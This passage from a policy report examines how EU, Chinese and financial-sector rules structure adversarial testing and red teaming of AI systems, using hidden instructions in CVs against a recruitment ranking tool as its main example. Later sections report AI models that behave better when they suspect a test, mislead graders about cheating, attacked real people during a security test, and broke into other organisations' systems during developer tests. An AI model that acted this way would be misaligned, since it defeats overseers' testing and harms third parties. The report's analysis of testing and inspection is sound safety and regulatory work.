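The draft prEN 18282 is supposed to fill that role for Article 15. It went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents lists adversarial testing and red-team testing separately. The headings on adversarial testing cover choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and what the testers assume the attacker knows. Red-team testing appears under "composite and red-team testing", which suggests exercises that combine several kinds of attack. Other headings cover the events that trigger a test and the acceptance criteria. The introduction allows a provider to replace a technique that is "not reasonably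 attainable" with another measure, if it can justify this in its technical documentation. The draft excludes conventional network security and does not replace requirements on fundamental rights. A provider that met it in full would therefore still have to look for the employment-gap penalty under Article 9.

ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned international technical specification (TS 42119-7), is to provide guidance on red teaming, including its terms, attack routes, planning, execution, reports and place in a system's life cycle. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and DIN's *Testing of AI* still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. A companion on text generators, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 8*, is to build on it.

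### The Chinese question banks

China sets numerical requirements. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and supports the procedure by which providers register services that could influence public opinion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation in 2026.

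At least 90 per cent of a service's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. These range from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, breaches of privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medical information, plain inaccuracy. An appendix of reference methods describes how to measure this:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
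| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% safe answers in each check |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first two tests, so the third bank contains questions that the service should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion, gender and health. It serves the same purpose as the honest CVs in the requirement for the ranking tool. The company must update all three banks at least once a month.

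This is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, because the testers draw prepared questions and do not adapt to the answers. The standard separately requires providers to monitor user input for injection and other attacks, but sets no success rate for resisting them.

The next table compares how far the four texts settle the nine matters. For the CEN-CENELEC draft it lists the headings.

| | *Code of Practice for GPAI* | ETSI | CEN-CENELEC | Standardization Administration of China |
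|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systemic risks | Security of all released AI systems | AI-specific attacks on high-risk systems | 31 risks in generated content |
| Threat model | Must match likely misusers | Threat analysis required | Relevant attacks, attacker's knowledge | None for the question banks |
| Access | "Adequate", with examples | Open | No separate heading | Questions and answers |
| Testers | Qualifications suggested, outsiders required with exemptions | Independent, skilled testers recommended | No separate heading | No qualifications set |
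| Effort | 20 business days as an example | Open | No separate heading | Minimum numbers of questions |
| Containment | Security measures for deep access | No rule specific to tests | No separate heading | No rule specific to tests |
| Pass mark | Company sets its own risk criteria | None | Acceptance criteria | 90%, 95% and 5% |
| Reporting | Report to the EU's AI Office | Sharing findings recommended | Documentation of testing | Records for the assessor |
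| Retest | New model may be exempt from outside tests | Recommended after major updates | Life-cycle triggers | Required after important updates |

### Fixed numbers or open wording

The Chinese approach is attractive because a small company knows how many questions it needs, an inspector can repeat the count, and a service that scores 89 per cent clearly fails.

A company can also prepare for a fixed test. The standard itself suggests that providers collect questions that draw risky answers from their model, use them to improve the model and then test it again. This is good engineering, but if the same questions appear in the assessment, the score mainly shows that the model has learned them. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are substantially different, and a company that writes its own question bank can choose easy ones. A company can also pass by chance. A service that would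 refuse 93 per cent of all forbidden questions has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95 per cent in a sample of 300, so a company that quietly repeated the test with new samples would probably pass before long.

The average can also hide serious failures. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, including terrorism and ethnic hatred. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only the minimum 50 on each of three risks, a service that failed all 150 and answered the rest safely would score about 92.5 per cent and pass this part of the assessment. The translation's editors also consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

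Open wording avoids some of these problems. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires techniques that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The phrase sets a stricter standard here than in data protection law, where the European Data Protection Board places the state of the art below the frontier of research. A signatory that kept using last year's attacks would soon fail to meet the Code's requirement.

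But only experts can say which techniques are at the forefront, and many of them work for the companies in question. The regulator has to show that a better technique existed, that the company could have used it and that it mattered. Until it does, the company's own interpretation prevails. Charnock and colleagues criticise the code for calling for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. This is slightly too harsh, since the code does list forms of access, including access to the model's internal calculations. However, the list applies only "as appropriate", so a company can grant much less and argue that this was enough.

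The law should leave attack techniques open because they change quickly. It can specify the length of a test, the number of testers, the languages and the events that trigger a retest, because these change slowly and an inspector can check them without being an expert. Open wording can also include a number as an example. The code gives the example of 20 business days, and a company that allowed its evaluators five would have to explain why.

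Numbers of this kind measure effort, and a team can work for 20 days without testing competently. The requirement therefore also needs a measure of results, which is harder to game if the vendor does not control the test cases. An outside body could keep a collection of altered CVs, renew it regularly and run each vendor's tool against it without showing the vendor the files. Its testers could still invent new attacks, and a tool that had only learned the old ones would do badly. Even a good score would cover only the attacks that someone had thought of.

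The main objection to such detailed minimums is cost. At €800 a day, the 60 days required for the ranking tool cost €48,000, which is €96 per customer for a vendor with 500 customers and €9,600 for a vendor with five. The code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office, the European Commission's body for general-purpose models, for support or resources for outside evaluations. A rule for recruitment tools could require fewer days from small vendors, but applicants can copy a trick from the internet just as easily when a small vendor's tool ranks them. A safer rule would keep the 300 pairs for every vendor, let vendors share the cost of preparing them, and adjust only the length of the open search to the number of people whose applications the tool ranks.

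## What adversarial test results show and how to check them

If the testers of the applicant-ranking tool produce a CV whose hidden instruction raises its score from 31 to 78, and a colleague gets the same result with the same file, the tool has a weakness, no matter how many other attacks failed. If the testers report that no attack worked, the tool may be robust, or the testers may have lacked skill, time or imagination, and the result looks the same in each case.

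A successful attack does not show how often applicants would discover the trick, particularly if the testers could see scores that applicants never see. A single jump in score may also be due to chance, since scores vary between runs. Majumdar and colleagues add that an organisation need not address every risk its testers identify, so someone has to decide how much a confirmed fault matters.

### No success in 300 tries

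The testing requirement for the ranking tool includes 300 pairs of CVs that differ only in hidden text. Suppose none of the 300 altered CVs gains more than the permitted two points. If each attack independently had a probability p of succeeding, the probability that all 300 would fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9 per cent for p = 1 per cent, and lower for any higher p. The testers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

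The tool also meets the requirement with three successes in 300. The measured rate is then 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper limit is about 2.6 per cent.

An attack success rate below 1 per cent may still be too high. One of the attackers in the tool's threat model is a CV-writing service that submits 500 applications. At a rate of 1 per cent, it could expect five successes and would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one.

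The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. If the testers wrote 30 hidden instructions and put each into ten CVs, an instruction that fails in one CV will probably fail in the other nine. If every instruction had the same result in all ten CVs, the test would amount to only 30 tries, and the upper limit would rise to 9.5 per cent.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Real attackers drop methods that fail and look for others, which may not be on the testers' list. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites a study in which evasion techniques such as invisible characters and lookalike letters got past widely used AI safeguards up to 100 per cent of the time. A ranking tool could resist white text in all 300 CVs and still follow every instruction written in lookalike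 letters, and testing another 3,000 CVs with white text would not reveal this.

### What a test report can claim

The provider can make several claims about the ranking tool after a test, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction raised this CV by 47 points | The file, the tool's version and the scores from repeated runs |
| None of 300 altered CVs gained more than two points | All the files and scores |
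| Attacks of this kind succeed less than 1 per cent of the time | Independent tries from a clearly described range of attacks |
| Three skilled testers found nothing more in 60 working days | Their experience, hours, access and the methods they tried |
| This version resists attacks better than the last one | The same attacks and the same effort on both versions |
| Nobody can manipulate the tool | No test can provide it |

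Small differences between versions are easy to overrate. If six of 300 attacks worked on the old version and three on the new one, the provider could advertise that it had halved the attack success rate, even though a split at least this favourable to the new version would occur about one time in four if the two were equally vulnerable. Srivastava and colleagues also warn against comparing success rates between different applications, since an attack that makes sense against a banking chatbot may be irrelevant to another product.

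Testers can also measure how much work an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed how long its red teams needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. Several hours of work would deter most nursing applicants, but a CV-writing service could still find it worthwhile because it can sell the method to 500 customers. The time also depends on the testers' skill, so a report that gives only the hours is incomplete.

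### Repeating the successes and the failures

The simplest way to check a test report is to repeat some of the attacks it lists. If the report on the ranking tool listed 40 successful attacks, an inspector could choose ten at random and run them on the version that the testers attacked. Each attack needs several runs, because one that works 30 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three runs and a 97 per cent chance in ten. Srivastava and colleagues note that success rates are specific to a session and may not be reproducible in an audit, and suggest averaging several runs.

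The provider also has to keep the tested version. If the supplier has since updated the model, an inspector who fails to repeat an attack cannot tell whether the testers made a mistake or the update removed the fault.

Repeating the successful attacks exposes invented or careless findings, but a weak team can pass this check because its few findings may all be genuine. The inspector should therefore also re-examine some of the attacks the report lists as failures. A hidden instruction might leave the applicant's score unchanged but make the tool's written summary of her much more flattering. A person or another AI model has to judge whether that summary is unfairly favourable, and may judge wrongly. If the inspector re-reads 60 of 300 summaries judged clean and finds three that the attack clearly influenced, the full set probably contains about 15.

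This kind of check must look at what the system did, because the system's own account can be misleading. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post about testing an Anthropic model for cheating, describes an automated grader that marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. peralice first suspected that the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations seemed honest. On closer inspection, the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

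### Estimating what the testers missed

Someone can measure how much a team overlooks by planting known faults in a copy of the tool, as a tester plants errors for a recruiter to catch. One fault might make the tool follow hidden instructions in Turkish but not in English. Another might make it rely on text in a file's properties, which recruiters don't see on the page.

Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults and the testers find 14, or 70 per cent. They also find seven real faults. If the real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, those seven are about 70 per cent of the total, so the tool had about ten real faults and about three remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the testers' true detection rate could plausibly be between 48 and 85 per cent.

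Planted faults are most useful when the testers report no real ones. If the testers found 18 of 20 planted faults, that result is good evidence that the tool has few faults of those kinds, but if they found only two, it is almost no evidence. However, engineers can plant only faults they can imagine, and these may be easier to find than the real ones. Engineers must also keep the list of planted faults from the testers and make sure that none of these faults reaches the version on sale.

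A second team can provide a similar estimate without planted faults. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second team has found two thirds of the first team's faults. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, there are 15 in total. The teams have found 14 of them, so about one remains. If only 2 faults were on both lists, the second team would have found a sixth of the first team's faults, and the same calculation would give a total of 60, of which the teams had found 20.

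This method is weak because it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Both teams tend to find the obvious faults first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of the remaining faults too low. Two teams trained by the same firm and using the same software may also miss the same faults. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few faults remain, while a small one strongly suggests that more testing is needed. For the ranking tool, a second team of language specialists and recruiters would be more useful than three more security engineers.

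### Testing again after a repair

After the provider repairs a fault, the testers should repeat the original attack often enough to notice if it still works occasionally. If the attack fails in all of ten runs, the result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent. If it fails in all of 60 runs, the upper limit falls to just under 5 per cent. The testers then try variations on the attack, as the testing requirement specifies.

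They should also rerun the honest CVs, including the scanned ones, in case the repair has damaged something else. They should run all these tests on the version that employers will receive, because a repair that works in the laboratory copy doesn't help applicants if the provider leaves it out of the release.

### Threat-led testing of European banks

All of these checks take place after the test or depend on the company's willingness to arrange them. In finance, EU law involves the authority from the start. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, available on EUR-Lex) requires selected financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers attack the institution's live systems, imitating the criminals or hostile states most likely to target it. The test also covers the staff and procedures that should detect and stop an attack, whereas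 a conventional penetration test often examines one system in isolation.

These tests used to be voluntary and followed a framework called TIBER-EU. The mandatory tests follow the same method. An official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a record of discussions on financial policy, said that around 80 banking groups had received notice that they must carry out a test. The European Central Bank is the authority in charge for banks classified as significant, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

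The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025, contains the current technical rules. A test proceeds as follows.

1. The authority selects the institutions. They include systemically important banks, payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, and some of the largest insurers and trading venues. The authority can exempt an institution if its risks do not justify a test.
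2. The institution appoints a small control team, which runs the test and keeps it secret from other staff. Within six months of the authority's notice, it proposes which critical functions the testers will attack and gives reasons for leaving out any others. The authority must approve this scope.
3. The control team chooses the testers. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. It must also provide five references from earlier work. The authority can block the contract. Significant banks may use only outside testers, while other institutions may use their own staff with permission but must hire outsiders for every third test.
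4. Specialists from outside the institution gather threat intelligence. They may belong to the same company as the testers if it keeps the two teams separate. They look for likely attackers, leaked passwords, imitation websites and anything useful that employees have posted online, which typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team then selects at least three attack scenarios, of which no more than one may be purely hypothetical.
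5. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and try to reach agreed targets, called flags. They report to the control team and the authority every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later stages of an attack.
6. After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders that a test took place. The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks, the defenders submit their own report and both sides replay the attack together. The institution then has eight weeks from the authority's acceptance of these reports to submit a summary and a plan for repairs, with the cause of each weakness and the people responsible for correcting it.
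7. The authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements.

An institution that uses all the time allowed takes more than a year to get from the first notice to the repair plan. Many of the 80 banking groups may therefore still be in their first mandatory test, and it is too early to judge whether the tests make successful attacks rarer.

The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack phase, whether the institution used its own testers, and which documents the authority examined, but it gives no pass or fail. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority issues it after its test manager has confirmed that the test followed the framework's rules. A bank can therefore receive the same attestation whether its testers captured every flag or none, which removes one reason to hire gentle testers or hide what they found.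 But someone who sees only the attestation cannot tell how well the bank did.

### What AI testing could borrow

The authority's early involvement is the part most worth copying, because an official who approved the scope, checked the testers' experience and received weekly reports can judge a test's quality much better than an inspector who sees only the finished records. For the ranking tool, the authority could reject a plan that tested only English CVs before the provider spent any money on it.

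Threat intelligence would also transfer, and would cost far less than in banking. Someone could collect the tricks that applicants share on social media and buy a few CVs from services that promise high scores, so that testers begin with attacks people use. A leg-up from the provider would also be useful. If the testers cannot get hidden text past the file reader, the provider could feed the text directly to the model and show what would happen if someone else succeeded.

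The European Commission's template for the testers' report is another good model. The testers must list the flags they reached and those they did not, the techniques that worked and those that failed, any departure from the plan, and every leg-up. A reader can thus see how much help a successful attack needed and what the testers tried without success. A template for AI would need several additions:

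- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the number of tries for each technique, and how many were merely variations;
- the working days and experience of each tester;
- what the testers could see and change at each stage;
- who or what judged whether an attack had succeeded, and how often a second check disagreed.

The entry for working days would fill a gap in the financial rules. The attestation gives the length of the attack phase in calendar days, so readers cannot tell how much work the testers did. Over 12 weeks, three people working full time would put in 180 working days, three times the number required for the ranking tool, but only 36 if each spent one day a week on the test.

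Other parts of the financial model fit AI badly. A threat-led test uses live systems, but a provider has to test a high-risk AI system before selling it, when no employer is using it yet. If the test used a live vacancy, a successful attack could also make a real applicant lose her interview. Three years between tests is far too long for a tool whose underlying model may change several times a year. Flags suit attacks with a clear end, such as reaching the payment system, but the ranking tool's penalty for employment gaps has no comparable target.

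The largest obstacle is scale, because the technical rules require the authority to take part in every phase and to assign a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. This is feasible for a limited number of large institutions, but no authority could do it for every vendor of recruitment software. Finance partly addresses this with pooled testing, in which several institutions that depend on one technology supplier test it together. Vendors that build on the same general-purpose model could likewise share a test of how it responds to hidden instructions, though each would still have to test its own file reader and scoring. An authority could closely supervise only the tools that rank the most people and spot-check the rest.

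### When a model suspects a test

The European Commission's reason for keeping threat-led tests secret from a bank's defenders is that staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would alter the result. Tests of an AI model can have the same problem if the model detects that it is being tested.

The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, while evaluation invariance is the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. A model that always recognises tests but never changes its behaviour would not be a problem for testers.

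Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of the automated audit conversations, the analysis linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer than it is.

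Peralice tried to measure the effect directly by giving models a programming task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the figures come from a single artificial task. Still, someone who ran only the version with the extra line would have wrongly concluded that Fable 5.2 rarely takes shortcuts.

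The small change for Fable 5.1 has two possible explanations. The model's behavior may not depend on whether it is in a test, or the model may have already identified the scenario as a likely test, so the extra line added no new information. This kind of comparison therefore detects a difference only if the model treats the version without that line as real work.

Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

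Bad behaviour in a test matters even if the model believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of AISI's security tests. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

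This evidence comes from agents that carry out long tasks, and a tool that only scores CVs has fewer opportunities to behave differently when it detects a test. But its testers can easily make the test recognisable. Three hundred CVs that arrive within an hour, share one layout and carry implausible names do not resemble the applications for a real vacancy. A better test would mix the altered CVs with realistic honest ones and spread them over several simulated vacancies. The testers could then run the same files with and without a statement that this is a test, and publish how often the hidden instructions worked in each case. If they worked on 12 of 300 CVs without the statement and on none with it, the provider should report the 12 successes.

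## How regulators can inspect both controls

A nurse whom the applicant-ranking tool placed 350th of 400 can complain to a national authority if she has grounds to believe that the tool breaches the AI Act. The official who opens her case will probably be the first outsider to examine the tool, because the Act lets the tool's maker assess its own compliance. No authority has yet handled such a case because the duties for recruitment tools apply only from 2 December 2027, though enforcement has already begun for general-purpose models.

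### Who checks a system before sale

Under the self-assessment procedure in Annex VI of the Act, the provider needs no outside approval. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years.

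The file must contain an assessment of the oversight measures, a description of the cybersecurity measures, and the test procedures with dated and signed reports. The provider must compile it before selling the system, so a provider that waits until an inspection to run its first adversarial test has already broken the law.

Annex VII involves a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and can access the training and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

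Notified bodies never assess recruitment tools. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms in a recital that biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses listed in Annex III that involve notified bodies. Even the makers of biometric systems may assess their own systems if they fully apply harmonised standards.

Products have their own assessment procedures. The body that certifies a medical device also checks the AI requirements, so a system like the insulin adviser in AESIA's guide would probably face an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the amendments, manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can do this only if they also apply standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's high-risk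 requirements. If the standard on human oversight is still missing in August 2028, when the duties for products begin, manufacturers will not be able to avoid outside assessment unless the Commission has issued specifications to replace it.

### What an authority may demand after sale

Which authority supervises a ranking tool's provider depends partly on who built the underlying model. A national market surveillance authority is responsible if the provider rents the model from another company, while the European Commission's AI Office is responsible if the provider developed the model itself. Either authority can inspect the provider. The employer remains under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

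Article 74 of the Act and the EU's general rules on product surveillance give a national authority access to the following evidence:

| Evidence | Condition | Use for human oversight | Use for adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Necessary for the authority's task | Planned alerts, any trials with recruiters | Test plans and signed reports |
| Training, validation and test data | Necessary for the authority's task | The 200 CVs with foreign diplomas | The 300 pairs with hidden text |
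| Automatic logs | Reasoned request, if the provider controls them | When the recruiter opened an alert and what she decided | Hidden instructions in real applications |
| Source code | Necessary to assess compliance, after checks based on data and documents have failed or fallen short | Whether a manager can bypass the hold on invitations | How the file reader treats invisible text |
| Premises and product samples | Unannounced visits and purchases under a cover identity | Actual workload and instructions | Whether the version on sale resists attacks |

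The logs may be the most useful evidence in the nurse's case. Suppose they show that the recruiter cleared 80 alerts in 12 minutes, or nine seconds each. The official can tell from the logs alone that she cannot have compared the extracted data with the original CVs. If she had taken four hours, the logs would show only that she had enough time. Logs can therefore disprove careful oversight but not prove it. The Act also generally requires companies to keep logs for only six months, so they may already have been deleted if a nurse learns after eight months that a tool ranked her.

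An authority can test the tool without the provider's cooperation by posing as an employer, subscribing, and uploading CVs with hidden instructions. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the authority to organise a technical test if the documents do not show whether a system's use has broken the law. The Act provides for these tests of the system but does not mention tests of the person who oversees it, so an authority that wanted to test the employer's recruiters with 50 faulty rankings would have to rely on its general powers of inspection or on the employer's consent.

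The 2026 amendments set out in more detail how the AI Office inspects the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them. They may also order the company to explain its system and to retain data, which would keep logs from expiring if the order comes early enough. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks periodic payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover or income for each day of delay.

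### Access to general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

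The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that run it. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation, and to have all the access that the provider's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission does not have to exhaust less intrusive methods first, whereas a national authority must do so before it reads a recruitment tool's code.

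The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. Otherwise the provider could see which attacks the evaluators tried and block those before the next visit.

Independent experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources when it judges their independence, as well as contracts with any model provider in at least the preceding 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who can test the most capable models have worked for one of the few companies that build them.

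In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

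These powers could also help in the nurse's case. If the national authority cannot finish its investigation because the model's supplier withholds information, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant.

### Which methods reveal most

The table ranks seven methods by how much a regulator can learn from them, based mainly on how much of the evidence the company controls. A company that chooses the cases, the date and the witnesses can prepare for all of them.

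| Rank | Method | What it reveals about oversight | What it reveals about adversarial testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The authority's own tests | Errors that recruiters miss in new cases | Attacks that the provider's testers missed | Cost and expertise |
| 2 | Unannounced checks | Workload, staffing and pressure on an ordinary day | Whether the tested version is the one in use | Covers one day at one employer |
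| 3 | Repeating the provider's tests | Whether other recruiters do as well | Whether reported results are genuine | Inherits easy test cases |
| 4 | Witnessed tests | How recruiters work when they try | The testers' skill and effort | The company can rehearse |
| 5 | Incident reports | Errors that somebody noticed | Attacks that somebody noticed | Silence proves little |
| 6 | Interviews | Whether managers discourage overrides | Findings missing from the report | Prepared or fearful answers |
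| 7 | Paper review | What the provider planned | What the testers reported | The company wrote it |

For human oversight, the order of the first two methods could be reversed, because an unannounced inspection may reveal that the recruiter has only 18 seconds for each applicant. The best evidence would come from combining the two methods by seeding errors in the recruiter's ordinary work.

Even a small number of the authority's own attacks can be informative. Suppose the provider reports that hidden instructions succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, and the authority tries 60 new ones and six work. If the true rate were 1 per cent and the attempts were independent, six or more would succeed by chance in only about one in 30,000 such tests. The provider could object that the authority's attacks were of a different kind. The objection would be statistically fair, but it would also be a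 damaging admission that the provider had not tested for such attacks.

Incident reports are fifth because they depend on somebody noticing the harm. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days of learning of them. But the nurse and the provider may never learn that the tool misread her diploma. Still, a single report can be more useful than a full set of documents, because the authority learns from it which tool to test and what to look for.

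Paper review ranks last among the inspection methods, but most inspections will rightly begin with it because it is inexpensive and a missing test report is itself a finding. An interview can then reveal what the file omits. An inspector might ask a tester which attack she would have tried with another week, or ask a recruiter when she last overruled the AI tool and how her manager reacted.

### Why checks of oversight stay on paper

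The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues shows how easily inspectors could stop at the bottom of this ranking. It classes all seven of its oversight activities as controls and none as tests, whereas five of its seven activities under technical robustness and safety are tests.

Three of the seven oversight activities concern whether users can give consent, set preferences and switch the AI off. They provide little evidence of whether a recruiter can protect an applicant. Three others cover manual override, company governance and tamper-evident logs. In the seventh, an assessor determines whether operators "are able to supervise" the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could test this with an experiment, but the activity is listed as a control in the mapping, so checking the screen and the training records would seem to be enough.

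The mapping is only slightly stricter about red teaming, since it requires the assessor to examine whether adversarial testing takes place. An inspector could check this off after reading a test report, without running any attacks.

Buscemi and colleagues present the mapping as reusable, open to revision and not exhaustive, and they regard controls and tests as complementary. The mapping's classification also reflects its sources, which include audit manuals and management standards that contain little on measuring people's performance. An authority that adopted the mapping should at least add a test of whether overseers catch deliberately planted errors.

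The ability to override a system, which Article 14 requires, does not show in the output. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a regulator can verify it "no better than a client can", and that both can observe only procedure, such as who received the task and what training they had. Procedure is a poor guide to that ability. Bauer cites a study in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that 40 clinicians made when AI helped them to diagnose knee injuries.

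Bauer therefore expects contracts to settle the matter until the high-risk duties apply. Only a provider that has kept people capable of stepping in can afford to promise a large payment if they fail. The promised payment has to grow as failures become harder to prove. If the client can prove only half of them, the payment must be at least twice the value at stake. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and the paper presents a theoretical model with calibrated figures, not a study of actual contracts.

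The argument is right about paper review and about the gradual loss of skill when a system is nearly always correct, but regulators can do more than it implies. They can arrive unannounced, obtain logs from many employers and run tests that a single customer could not afford. A contract also protects the wrong person in the nurse's case, because the employer would receive the payment and may not mind that a qualified applicant went unnoticed as long as somebody competent filled the post. A regulator cannot observe an ability directly, but it can estimate it from performance in a sample of cases, with a stated margin of error, as it does for most products.

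### How much access auditors need

An auditor who can only type questions and read the answers has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is not enough. Auditors who can also examine and modify a model's internal workings can find stronger attacks and hidden capabilities. Those who can read about its development, including its training data and the company's own test results, know better where to look. On paper, the Commission's new rules allow all these kinds of access.

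Black-box access would be enough to show that a hidden instruction works on the ranking tool, but not why it works. An auditor who could also see the text that the tool extracted from the file would know within minutes whether the fault lay in the file reader or in the language model, and could choose the next attack accordingly. Wider access increases the risk that a model's weights will leak, and the company can never regain control of a leaked copy. Access at the company's premises, or through a secure connection that prevents copying, reduces this risk.

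*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify the safety and security claims of the leading developers. Its levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Auditors would examine the organisation as well as the model, which suits both controls because staff who ignore an alarm can defeat either. The proposal's weakness, as in financial auditing, is that a company that selects and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. An authority could instead assign auditors from a list and set their fees. The Commission's power to keep a standing list of experts is a modest step towards this.

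### Whether the law reaches tests before release

Several AI models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 during tests by their developers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the exercise.

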